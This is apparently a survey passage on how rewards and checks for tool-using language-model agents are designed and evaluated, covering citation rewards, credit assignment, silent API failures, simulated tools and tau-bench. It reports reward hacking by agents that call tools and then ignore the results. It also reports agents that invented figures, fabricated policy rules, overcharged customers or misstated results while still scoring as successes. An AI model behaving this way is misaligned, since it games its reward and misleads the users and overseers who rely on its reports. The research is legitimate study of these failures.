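Ma and colleagues interpret the 94.6% as a sign of severe tool-call hacking. However, an agent might search so often because search results are enough to answer most questions, and dividing calls evenly isn't a goal in itself.

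In their other, more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text that a tool returned with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next point, while the Proof-of-Use agent noted that nothing relevant had come back and tried another tool. They describe this contrast as consistent across questions, but they show only one example and don't report what share of calls were hollow, so the test shows that the behaviour exists but not how common it is.

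Proof-of-Use requires the agent to state after each tool result whether the result was helpful and, if so, to cite the passages it relied on. The reward is the average of three parts, or −1 if the overall format is broken.

- The citation score is +1 for a step with valid, consistent citations and −1 otherwise, averaged over the steps.
- The sensitivity score tests one randomly chosen step. If the agent called a result helpful, software replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of "yes, helpful" falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the agent called the result unhelpful, software inserts a plausible, relevant passage and rewards a rise.
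- The answer score is the average of F1 against the stored answer and a judge's rating of whether the answer follows from the cited passages.

The formula gives the following rewards, if an agent that really reads its sources has a sensitivity score of 0.7.

| Output | Citations | Sensitivity | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from memory, no calls | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Correct from memory, with valid but irrelevant citations | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
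| Wrong, but follows from the cited sources | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Correct and follows from the cited sources | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |

The agent still gets a higher reward for making calls and ignoring the results than for making no calls, but using the sources raises the reward further. Unlike TRICE, this reward ranks a wrong answer based on evidence above a correct one from memory. That seems right for a research assistant whose user will check the sources, but less so for one whose user just wants the answer. The sensitivity score also has a weakness. The plausible passages that software inserts may be false, so the agent learns to respond to relevant text whether or not it is reliable.

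The Proof-of-Use agent averaged 67.0% with the judge over the seven sets of questions, compared with 61.8% for the original DeepResearcher. The gain in F1 was smaller, from 53.9 to 56.9. Only part of the improvement may come from the reward, since the new agent also had the knowledge graph and learned from example runs written by GPT-5 before RL began. The knowledge graph alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. On two sets of biomedical questions, where all the agents received a search tool they had never trained with, DeepResearcher with the knowledge graph scored 37.1% and 42.4%, and Proof-of-Use scored 45.6% and 48.7%.

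### One score for the calls and the reply

Even a reward that grades both the tool calls and the final reply can reinforce the wrong part of an output. In *SLCA-GRPO*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to GRPO assigning the same advantage to every token, in both the calls and the reply.

Two customer requests illustrate the problem. In one, a user asks where order 4421 is. The reference call fetches the order's status, but the model fetches its full history. The last entry happens to show that the order is out for delivery and due at 5 p.m., so the model's reply is correct. In the other, a user asks whether a shop can refund an order to the original payment method. The model makes both correct calls, and the results show that opened items qualify only for store credit. It still replies "Yes", because the order is within the 30-day return window.

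Zhan and colleagues grade the calls by comparing them with reference calls:

R_tool is a weighted sum of five terms: format (0.10), tool names (0.25), argument names (0.15), values (0.20) and number of calls (0.30).

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and the last one is 1 only if the first step contains the expected number of calls. A well-formed call to the wrong tool therefore scores 0.4. A judge rates the reply from 0 to 1 after reading the question, the tools' results and the reply, but not the calls.

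Suppose the model writes four outputs for the order-status request. Standard GRPO adds the two rewards and computes one advantage per output. *Segment-Locked Credit Assignment* (SLCA) computes separate advantages for the calls and the reply, and applies each only to the tokens in that part.

| Output | R_tool | R_reply | Standard GRPO, all tokens | SLCA, call tokens | SLCA, reply tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
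| Wrong call, good reply | 0.4 | 1 | +0.34 | −1 | +1 |
| Right call, bad reply | 1 | 0 | −0.34 | +1 | −1 |
| Right call, good reply | 1 | 1 | +1.37 | +1 | +1 |
| Wrong call, bad reply | 0.4 | 0 | −1.37 | −1 | −1 |

In the first two rows, standard GRPO reinforces the wrong call and discourages the right one. The reply scores dominate the sum because they vary more within the group than the call scores. Doubling the weight of the call score would correct both signs in this example. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the best reweighting achieved about half of SLCA's improvement over standard GRPO.

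The evaluation used 4,000 held-out requests from Toucan, a collection of tool-use conversations, with a language model simulating the tools. SLCA raised the success rate from 74.1% to 76.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model, from 76.6% to 79.1% for a 7-billion one, and from 77.0% to 79.0% for an 8-billion one. It also scored higher on BFCL and τ²-bench. For the smallest and largest models, the judge rated standard GRPO's replies higher, even though its tool calls were worse.

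But "success" here means an R_tool of at least 0.9, which isn't the same as completing the user's task. By this formula, a call that books Leo's meeting for 180 minutes scores 0.96, because one wrong value out of five lowers the score by only 0.04. A call that invites the other Leo also scores 0.96, so both calls count as successes. In another of Zhan and colleagues' examples, a model compares two share prices correctly but scores only 0.65, because it fetches the prices one after the other and makes an unnecessary search first.

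SLCA therefore brings back the restriction that answer matching removed. The order-history call gave the user the right information, so it's debatable whether training should discourage it. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their score may undervalue valid alternatives to the reference calls.

Training also needs to discourage the model from skipping tool calls. If a request requires a tool and the model calls none, SLCA replaces the reward with −0.5, however good the reply. When Zhan and colleagues stopped training the reply on its quality but kept this penalty, success on Toucan barely changed, at 78.7%. When they removed the penalty as well, the model failed to make a call in 14.2% of cases and success fell to 67.5%.

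### A rising judged reward with falling success

Zhan and colleagues also ran ToolPO, an earlier method that combines a score for the outcome with a score for the tool calls. The outcome score applies to every token, and the call score is added only for tokens in the calls. A judge provided the outcome score by labelling each output "solved" or "unsolved". The training records show a different problem in each model.

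| Model | Success on Toucan | Other changes during training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% to 51% | The judged reward rose from 0.24 to 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% to 20% | Valid calls per output fell from 1.91 to 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fell to about 32% | Calls per output rose from 1.71 to 3.98, when about 2 were needed |

The 7-billion-parameter model increasingly left tool calls unclosed, mostly after step 80, so software couldn't read them. The judge that rated reply quality still gave its replies an average score of 0.61.

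The result for the smallest model is harder to interpret. Its success rate fell, with more of its outputs below the 0.9 threshold, but its average R_tool rose from 0.75 to about 0.84, so on average its calls agreed better with the references than before. Its scores for tool names and arguments also ended higher than after SFT. The judged reward and the success rate did move in opposite directions, but that doesn't establish that the model became worse at helping users.

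These records come from single runs of a competing method that Zhan and colleagues adapted to their training environment. The final success rates agree with averages over three runs, so the declines weren't accidents of one run. When the researchers replaced the judge with a rule that required agreement with the reference calls, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 77.4% instead of 20.0%. This suggests that the judged reward helped cause the collapse, although the rule had an advantage on this test because the success measure uses much the same comparison.

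Training on a judged outcome doesn't always cause a collapse. In a separate experiment, Zhan and colleagues replaced R_tool with a judge's verdict of solved or unsolved and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model. It reached 73.5% with standard GRPO and 76.4% with SLCA. The collapse in the ToolPO runs seems to have depended on how ToolPO combined the judged score with the rest of the reward.

### Credit for tools only when the answer is right

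Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, took nearly the opposite approach to SLCA and made the credit for tool use depend on the outcome. They trained a model to decide which of two long answers to a question is better, with the help of search engines for Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. The reward is

R = R_answer + λ · R_tool if the decision is correct, and 0 otherwise.

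R_answer is 1 for a correct decision, R_tool measures whether the model chose suitable tools, and λ is 0.5. The next table compares this reward with one that gives the same credit for tools unconditionally.

| Output | Conditional credit | Unconditional credit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision, suitable tool | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct decision, no tool | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong decision, suitable tool | 0 | 0.5 |
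| Wrong decision, no tool | 0 | 0 |

When Hu and colleagues removed the credit for using tools, the model avoided searching, wrote shorter outputs and became noticeably less accurate. When they gave the credit unconditionally, it searched too much during and after training. The conditional reward avoided both problems, and doubling λ made no statistically significant difference. With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model got 91.3% of its decisions right on three test sets built in the same way as its training data. An existing judge model of the same size, further trained on the same data but without tools, reached 68.0%.

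The trained model is a judge rather than an assistant, and it chooses between only two options, so a model that picks a suitable tool, ignores the results and guesses would still receive the full 1.5 half the time. Conditional credit would also give the model nothing for its correct calls in the refund case, where only its reply was wrong.

Unconditional credit does not always lead to excessive searching. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to associate a cue in the request with web search. The cue raised their search rate by up to 39.2 points on maths problems that required running code instead. Rewarding the agents based on whether each tool was necessary almost entirely removed the effect. SLCA also rewards good calls regardless of the reply's quality, and its models ended training with slightly fewer steps of tool use than those trained with standard GRPO. The difference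 is probably that both rewards penalise unnecessary calls, whereas the unconditional version of Hu and colleagues' reward mainly credited suitable ones.

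## Running the call and reading what comes back

With *execution feedback*, software runs the model's call and uses what comes back, such as an error message or a result, to decide whether to keep the call as a training example or how much reward to give it. Unlike matching a call or a final answer, this method requires no stored answer for comparison.

Many of the tools in this section are web APIs, services that programs can call over the internet. Their responses carry a numeric status code. The code 200 means the server handled the request, codes in the 400s mean it rejected the request, and codes in the 500s mean the server itself failed. The simplest execution check accepts any call that returns 200 or, for a function on the developer's computer, finishes without an error.

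### What an error-free run proves

If a call runs without an error, the tool existed, it was reachable, and its code didn't reject the arguments. This can show more than a schema check does. Both calendar schemas in the section on format accepted the date 2026-13-45, which real calendar software would probably reject. But an error-free run doesn't prove that the tool used all the arguments, or that they were the ones the user meant, as with the invitation to the other Leo.

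An error also doesn't prove that the call was bad. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report in *StableToolBench* that only 44.4% of their calls to the web APIs in ToolBench still succeeded. Researchers had used this collection of more than 16,000 APIs to train and test models. Most of the other calls failed because the service was no longer available, and some because it refused authorisation. An execution check would have counted good calls to these services as failures.

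*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) tested models on 108 long tasks in real software, including mail servers and online shops. It found no significant correlation between a model's success rate and how often its calls raised errors during execution, although most models did worse on runs with tool errors than on runs without any. The paper suggests that an error message may show a model how a tool works, so that it can adjust its next call. A reward that penalises every failed call could therefore discourage some useful exploration as well as mistakes.

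### APIGen's three checks

In *APIGen*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) measured how many bad examples remain after software has run the calls. They collected 3,673 working tools, nearly all web APIs from ToolBench, and asked four language models to write user requests and the calls that should answer them. Each item then went through three checks.

1. A format check discarded items that didn't parse, or that used a function or argument missing from the tool descriptions.
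2. An execution check ran the calls and discarded those that failed.
3. A meaning check gave another language model the request, the available functions, the calls and their results. It answered yes or no to whether the calls matched what the request asked for.

The target was 40,000 items per model, although the published counts for Mixtral-8x7B add up to only 39,000.

| Model that wrote the items | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed meaning check | Kept | Share of error-free items that failed the meaning check |
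|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 | 6% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 | 32% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 | 34% |

Running the calls was worthwhile because it removed 43% of the well-formed items from DeepSeek-Coder-33B and 9% of those from DeepSeek-V2. But an error-free run was much less reliable evidence of a correct call when a weaker model had written the call, since about a third of the items that ran without error then failed the meaning check.

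The last column only approximates the rate of false passes. The same model wrote both the request and the call, so the meaning check may have rejected some items because no call could have answered the request. It also rejected results that contained an error message the execution check had missed. And the checker was a language model, which wrongly accepts some items and wrongly rejects others.

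Three people inspected 600 of the roughly 60,000 items that Liu and colleagues released, all from the two strongest models. They found problems in 28 (4.7%), such as an inaccurate argument value or an unnecessary call. The meaning check had already rejected 13% of these two models' items that ran without an error. If all those rejections were right, about 17% of the items that ran without an error were flawed. The true figure is lower if the check also rejected good items, but nobody inspected a sample of the rejected ones.

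The released items make up the xLAM dataset, which supplied most of the reference calls for Tool-N1. At a fault rate of 4.7%, about 2,800 of its 60,000 items would be flawed.

Liu and colleagues also put rejected items back into the training data. Adding either those that had failed the meaning check or those that had failed execution lowered BFCL scores, and scores fell more for a model with 1.3 billion parameters than for one with 7 billion. So the rejected items did harm on balance, though this doesn't show that each rejection was correct.

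### Normal responses to misread requests

A *silent failure* is a call that returns a normal-looking response even though the tool ignored or misread part of the request. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial service that finds people by job and employer. The researchers sent it four nearly identical calls, and all four returned status 200 with no error message.

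| Seniority | Number of employees | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

The service uses "vp" for vice president and a comma to separate the two ends of a range. The second call uses a reasonable synonym for "vp" and returns nobody, which wrongly suggests that companies of that size have no vice presidents. The third call has a hyphen instead of the comma. It returns exactly as many people as the fourth, which has no company-size filter, so the service must have discarded the third call's filter. The result is nearly six times too large, and most of the people in it work at companies of the wrong size.

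If a model wrote these four calls during GRPO training, a reward for status 200 would give each of them an advantage of zero. If a developer also required at least one result, the call with the synonym would get −1.73 and the other three +0.58 each, so training would reinforce the two calls that ignore company size as strongly as the correct one. The stricter rule would also penalise correct searches that match nobody.

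APIGen's meaning check might not help either. A list of vice presidents looks relevant to a request for vice presidents, and a checker given only the first few names has no evidence that the list is too long.

### A test with three calls

A single response can't show whether the tool discarded a filter, so Li and colleagues compare three calls that differ in one parameter. Call A gives the parameter a valid value, call B gives it an altered value that a language model could plausibly write, such as a synonym or a different separator, and call C omits it. Software then compares how many results each call returns and what the first five are.

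| Response to call B | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An error | Honest error |
| Same as A | The service understood the altered value |
| Empty, although A is not | Silent failure: no results |
| Same as C | Silent failure: the service dropped the filter |
| Anything else | Silent failure: the service reinterpreted the value |

In the people search, the call with the hyphen is B, the first call in the table is A and the last is C.

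Li and colleagues sent call C twice because a live service's data can change between calls. One service found 3,216,043 records and, two calls later, 3,216,042. They discarded 37 results because the two responses to C differed, and 17 of these would otherwise have counted as silent reinterpretations. They also repeated every rejected call, because one vendor returned the code for an invalid request when requests arrived too fast. They excluded a parameter if A and C gave the same response, because the test could not then detect a dropped filter. The service may always ignore some of the 42 parameters excluded for this reason, so the test probably undercounts silent failures.

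They scored 219 altered values for 71 parameters from 27 vendors. The results below leave out the values that a service still interpreted correctly.

| Where the API states which values it accepts | Silent failures |
|---|---|
| In the schema, in a form that software can check | 0 of 111 |
| Only in a written description | 44 of 61 |

The contrast is limited evidence about vendors because all the calls went through Monid, a platform that gives access to many vendors' services and first checks each request against the schema. Monid's software raised 110 of the 111 honest errors in the first row, and those calls never reached a vendor. The zero therefore shows that a validator can enforce a machine-readable rule. The second row provides the evidence about vendors, since all 44 of its silent failures came from them, on calls that had passed Monid's check. Vendors returned only 14 errors in the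 whole study.

Monid's error messages were also more useful than the vendors'. They named the faulty parameter and listed the permitted values. The vendors' messages stated only that the input was invalid, so a model would have had to guess how to fix it.

All four authors disclose ties to Monid. They note that the findings don't make the platform's vendors look good, but the findings do make a platform that does validation look useful. The sample also isn't random, since it contains only services on Monid that return information, cost at most two cents per call and accept a valid call that the researchers could construct.

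To see how widespread the underlying gap is, Li and colleagues also examined 2,501 public API descriptions from outside Monid, with 721,320 parameters. Apart from type, only 15.2% of the parameters had any restriction that software could check. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one restriction appeared only in the written text. But only 0.3% of parameters had a list of permitted values that appeared only in text, compared with 2.4% on Monid. The kind of failure in the people search may therefore be more common in descriptions written by hand for AI agents than in public APIs generally.

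### What the agents told users

Li and colleagues then gave ordinary requests to twelve language models and ran the resulting calls on live services. The description of one parameter, a person's department, gave one example, "executive", of about eighteen accepted values. In all 88 attempts, the models wrote a value that the service didn't recognise. It accepts "hr", for example, but returns nothing for "human_resources". For two other parameters of the same service, whose descriptions listed every permitted value, the models failed in 9 of 178 attempts.

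In a further experiment, the models received the response and could make more calls before answering the user. Of these runs, 94 ended with an empty result because of an unrecognised value, not because nobody matched. Another language model classified the answers.

- In 41% of the runs, the answer wrongly stated that no such people existed. In 28%, it did so without any caveat. One answer reads, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies."
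- In 12%, the answer contained an invented figure.
- In 12%, the model tried a different value before it answered. None of these 11 attempts recovered the data.

The models that tried again mostly went through synonyms. For information security staff, they tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the accepted value was "it". One model removed the filter and received more than 42 million records, the same kind of error that the hyphen caused in the people search.

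Most answers included a caveat, such as a warning that the database might not cover all companies. This is better than a flat denial, but the user has even less information than the model for finding the mistake.

### Listing the permitted values

Li and colleagues tested a simple repair, moving the accepted department values into the schema as a fixed list. Silent failures fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. The models mostly kept to such lists without constrained decoding. Across all parameters with a list, only 3 of 395 calls contained a value outside it, and a validator could have rejected those.

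A permitted value can still be the wrong one. None of the department values that Li and colleagues recovered means engineering. With the list in the schema, a model asked for engineers has to choose another value, perhaps "it" or "product", and the search then returns people who may not be engineers. The measured improvement is in calls that the service can process, and those calls don't always give users what they asked for.

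Another service in the study shows how this can happen. Its description of a car's condition reads "used or new", but the service also accepts "cpo" for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 attempts and received 21 plausible listings of the wrong kind. Li and colleagues call this a *semantic downgrade*. Their three-call test can't detect it, because the service did what the call requested. Here a complete list in the schema solved the problem, because it included "cpo".

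All 88 failures involve one parameter of one service. On two other services, the car search and one that expected language codes such as "en", the models never received an empty result because of an unrecognised value. The documentation didn't list the language codes, but they are an international standard and every model used them. A missing list of values is a problem mainly when the values are hard to guess.

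### Evidence from other services

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), who have no ties to Monid, found silent failures in free public services as well. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, they tested 15 APIs for research data, such as catalogues of genes, species and scientific papers, by sending each one a few plausible but wrong filter names. Ten of the APIs returned status 200 and the unfiltered count for at least one wrong name, and the largest of these counts was 691 times too high. An eleventh failed silently in another way.

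Dip and colleagues also built a catalogue of 400 records in which they could switch such faults on. Seven open models reported a wrong count in 74% of the runs with a fault. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which are newer and stronger, did so in 59% to 89% of runs.

The researchers' remedy is an execution check that needs no reference answer. If a filter works, the records that satisfy a condition and the records that don't must add up to the total:

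N(F and C) + N(F and not C) = N(F),

where N is the number of records the service reports, F stands for the other filters and C is the condition under test. In the people search, F is "vice president" and C is "51 to 200 employees". With a working filter, the numbers would be 28,417 + 132,467 = 160,884. If the service ignored the size condition, both terms on the left would be 160,884, and the sum would be twice the total.

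A failed test doesn't supply the right count. When software applied the test and withheld every count that failed, wrong answers from the open models fell from 74.0% to 1.7%, but correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. In nearly all the other runs, the models answered that the count couldn't be determined. When the open models were only warned that a count had failed, they usually reported it anyway, so 70.1% of answers were still wrong.

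The equation also misses faults that affect all three counts consistently. In a test without a language model on six new types of fault, withholding unverified counts reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

A developer could use the same equation to filter training data or set a reward, though this would take two extra calls per condition. It would catch the discarded company size but not a semantic downgrade or an invitation to the wrong Leo, because in those cases the tool does what the call specifies.

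### Simulated tools in place of live ones

Running every call on a live service is often impractical in training. Calls can have side effects, such as sending invitations to real people, and *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also mentions fees and limits on the number of requests. Live services also change, so scores from different months may not be comparable. Many developers therefore replace the tools with software that imitates them.

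StableToolBench stores and simulates responses for the tools in the ToolBench collection. When a model makes a call, the system first looks for a stored response to exactly the same call. If it has none, it tries the real service. If that fails, GPT-4 writes a response based on the tool's documentation and up to five real examples. Guo and colleagues disabled half of the working tools and found no significant change in models' scores. Without the simulator, disabling tools had lowered scores considerably. Three people who compared real and simulated responses for 70 APIs couldn't reliably tell which were real.

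The same researchers, Guo, Cheng and colleagues, later trained a dedicated simulator called MirrorAPI (*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, 2025). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 95,000 pairs of requests and responses from more than 7,000 APIs. Most of the evidence for its realism comes from tools in its training data. On successful calls to those tools, its responses scored between 74 and 86 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of shared word sequences. On tools outside that data, it scored 36, still higher than GPT-4o's 13. In a more practical test, on 158 requests for which the real tools still worked, several agents succeeded about as often with MirrorAPI as with the real tools, but much less often when GPT-4o simulated the tools.

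Li and colleagues object that simulators can't reproduce silent failures, because their responses agree with the documentation, and no documentation mentions that the service will discard a filter. Suppose a model calls a simulated people search with "51-200". The simulator probably returns people at companies of that size, so training rewards the hyphenated format even though the real service discards the filter.

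MirrorAPI learned from real responses, so it could in principle have learned this behaviour too. But its developers used GPT-4o to remove pairs in which the response didn't match the documentation, because poorly written documentation was harming the simulator. This filter would also tend to remove the silent failures that GPT-4o could recognise. The developers kept about 10,000 failed calls so that the simulator would learn to return errors for bad arguments.

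The objection doesn't apply to all simulation. Some of StableToolBench's stored responses come from live services and may include silent failures, although each is returned only when a model repeats the original call exactly. A developer who knows about a fault can also program it into a simulated tool, as Dip and colleagues did with their catalogue. But a simulator built from documentation can't reveal a fault that its developer doesn't know about.

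*Gecko* lets a model test its calls on simulated tools before it uses the real ones. Fixed rules caught every schema violation, but a language model checking for wrong values in otherwise valid arguments caught only 63% to 71% of them. Zhang and colleagues then had a judge decide whether multi-turn tasks from BFCL had succeeded, and compared its verdicts with the benchmark's own.

| Responses that the judge saw | Successful tasks marked as failures | Failed tasks marked as successes |
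|---|---|---|
| From the real tools | 3.3% | 12.5% |
| From simulated tools | 8.7% | 12.5% |

Simulation added false fails but no false passes in this test. Rehearsal still raised GPT-4o's average BFCL score from 76.9% to 84.6%. But BFCL's tools work as described, so the kind of silent failure seen in the people search could not occur.

### Training on runs that worked

In APIGen, a model writes a request and a call, and many items fail when software runs the call. In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) instead write the request last.

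1. A language model describes each tool, including which of its inputs must come from another tool's output.
2. Language models write abstract plans, such as "identify a company, retrieve its accounts, analyse them".
3. A search program fills each step with a specific tool whose inputs the earlier steps can supply.
4. Software chooses the values and runs the whole chain. It discards the chain if a call fails or returns unusable output.
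5. A language model checks that the chain is coherent. It then writes three user requests that the chain could answer, from explicit to vague, with a reference answer.

With this method, 80.8% of 3,203 chains were valid. Ouajdi and colleagues used 1,000 of the resulting examples to train two Qwen3.5 models and tested them on 200 other tasks. They measured how often numbers in the final answer matched those in the reference answer. The main SFT runs computed the loss only on the calls and the final answer, not on the written reasoning.

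| Model | Tool calls that failed | Tasks with a final answer | Numbers matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before SFT | 6.11% | 41.0% | 5.5% |
| 4 billion, after SFT | 0.23% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| 9 billion, before SFT | 0.07% | 53.5% | 5.9% |
| 9 billion, after SFT | 0.07% | 86.0% | 8.3% |
| 9 billion, after SFT that included the reasoning | 0.05% | 17.5% | 6.4% |

After SFT, fewer than 1 in 400 of the smaller model's calls failed, yet under 10% of the numbers matched. The model in the last row would rank best of the five by rate of failed calls, which was close to zero, but it made nearly seven calls per task and reached a final answer in only 17.5% of tasks.

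The match rates, which were below 10%, may understate how many answers were correct. Software compared the numbers in order of appearance, so an answer that began with a year missing from the reference could fail on every later number. For the vaguer requests, another chain of calls might have given a different but reasonable answer. If tasks without a final answer counted as zero, as they presumably did, the larger model's match rate per completed answer was about 11% before SFT and 10% after it. It therefore improved by finishing more often, not by giving more accurate numbers.

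Writing the request last guarantees a working chain of calls, but only in the sense that the software detects no errors. If a people search in the chain dropped its filter for company size, the run would still count as valid. The language model would then write a question about vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees, and the dataset would store the unfiltered result, 160,884, as the correct answer.

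## Checking the final state and the way it was reached

Running a call shows whether the tool accepts it, but not whether the user's calendar now holds the right meeting. A *state check* compares the data stored after the run, such as database rows, files or calendar entries, with the data that the task should have produced. Of the automatic checks, this comes closest to measuring task success. It requires a simulated environment, and someone has to work out the right end state for every task.

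### How τ-bench and τ²-bench score a conversation

In τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent works for an airline or an online shop. It has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database, and it talks with a customer played by a language model. Each task stores a hidden instruction for the customer and the changes that the agent should make. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know the savings for both. At the end, the only change to the database should be the water bottle's return, and the agent's messages should contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

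The reward is

r = r_action × r_output.

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the stored goal, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Each is 0 otherwise. Reading doesn't change the database, so the agent can look things up in any order and any number of times.

Checking the final state only works if each task has a single correct end state. If an instruction didn't mention a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time, and even a faultless agent would fail some runs. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity. They ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks with few or no successes.

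According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench still require both the right database and the right information. For the telephone company, Barres and colleagues instead built tasks out of small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode. Each fault comes with functions that create it, functions that fix it and *assertions*, which test a condition such as "the phone has service". Software confirms that the full fix solves the task and that no earlier step does. Combining the faults gave 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114.

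Success on a telephone task depends only on the assertions. Any end state in which the phone works passes, but so does an unwanted change elsewhere unless an assertion covers it.

### Routes, side effects and traces

The table applies a full state comparison to the meeting with Leo.

| What the assistant does | Comparison with reference calls | Comparison with the goal state |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up Leo and checks for conflicts in the opposite order to the reference | Can fail | Passes |
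| Creates the event twice | Passes under ToolRL's published formula | Fails |
| Uses the title "Leo, 30 min" | Fails | Fails if the comparison includes titles |
| Invites the other Leo, deletes that event and creates the right one | Fails | Passes |
| Creates the right event but tells the user that it starts at 16:00 | Passes | Passes unless software also checks the reply |

A state check accepts different routes and catches the duplicate event, but it covers only what remains at the end. The other Leo received an invitation and then a cancellation, and the final calendar shows neither, so the check misses them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in τ-bench, where an agent can violate the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still get the full reward. They say that this reward may be necessary for success but is not sufficient.

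An agent can also fail the database check without being at fault, because the simulated customers make mistakes. Barres and colleagues examined 100 airline conversations and counted 47 customer errors, 13 of which made the task impossible. An agent that carefully does what a confused customer asks can end up with the wrong database, which the benchmark counts as the agent's failure.

### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

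How often does an agent reach the right state in the wrong way? Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a *corrupt success*. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, describes a run along four axes:

- *Utility* is success by the benchmark's own standard.
- *Efficiency* covers time, tokens, turns and redundant calls.
- *Interaction quality* covers the effort demanded of the user, the agent's tone, and whether it respected the user's wishes.
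- *Procedural integrity* covers whether the agent's actions and statements agree with the policy and with the tools' results.

The method then counts a run as a success only if it passes the benchmark's check and all six tests below. Each test gives 0 or 1, and the method multiplies these scores, so a single violation makes the run a failure.

| Test | What it requires | A violation that Cao and colleagues found |
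|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions follow the rules | Changing a booking's destination, which the policy forbids |
| Policy faithfulness | It describes the rules correctly | Inventing a 48-hour free cancellation period |
| Execution consistency | It does what it says it does | Agreeing to transfer a customer, then not doing so |
| Data faithfulness | Its statements agree with the tools' results | Quoting a total of $282 when the results implied $542 |
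| Intent adherence | It respects the user's stated wishes | Offering a transfer that the customer had already refused |
| Question fulfilment | It answers the user's questions | Transferring a customer whose question was still open |

Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench, with four attempts at each task.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate with gate | Successes with a violation | pass^4 | pass^4 with gate |
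|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

In retail, Mistral's model scored higher than Kimi without the gate and lower with it. The other axes would not have revealed this weakness. Mistral's model was the fastest of the three and answered nearly every question, but in the airline domain its statements matched the tools' results in only 45% of runs.

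### How serious the violations were

GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own. It read the policy, the task's stored solution and the full transcript, and named the turn where each violation occurred. Cao and colleagues checked 150 randomly chosen verdicts and confirmed 134. They also reviewed all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged, and judged that 124 contained real violations. The three models had roughly 300 airline successes between them, so about 42% had confirmed violations.

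These reviews covered only what the judge had flagged, so they don't measure how many violations it missed. The human verdicts are also sometimes inconsistent. GPT-5 and Mistral's model both told the same simulated customer that she couldn't add insurance to an existing booking. The case studies credit GPT-5 with a correct refusal but list the same statement from Mistral's model as a fabricated rule.

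Some violations would clearly matter to a user, including two in runs that ended with the correct database state. In one, Mistral's model told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got his agreement and charged him $209. In the other, Kimi moved a customer to a flight that left at 11 p.m. and told him it left at 5 p.m.

In other cases the damage is harder to see. Kimi twice offered to refund a customer to a travel certificate and, when the tool rejected the certificate, used the customer's gift card without asking. Cao and colleagues describe this as charging an unauthorised payment method, but both customers were receiving money, and the stored solutions used the gift card too. Kimi also told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified and didn't mention that cabin upgrades are an exception, which matters only if the customer might want an upgrade.

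Sometimes the company would suffer and the user would benefit. GPT-5 looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member. The lookup returned a regular membership, but GPT-5 still described her as Gold in its note to a human colleague. The colleague might then have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

The range of 27% to 78% therefore includes successes with any flagged violation, however minor, and the share that would harm a user must be smaller. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the gate treats all violations alike and suggest weighting them by risk.

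### Successes by accident

The same review exposed flaws in the benchmark. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel or change a ticket, and the policy allows neither. The stored goal is an unchanged database. GPT-5 correctly refused both requests, although it also tried to transfer her after she had ruled that out. It then found her a new flight for $186. She accepted, but the simulator put its end-of-conversation marker in the same message, so GPT-5 had no chance to book the flight.

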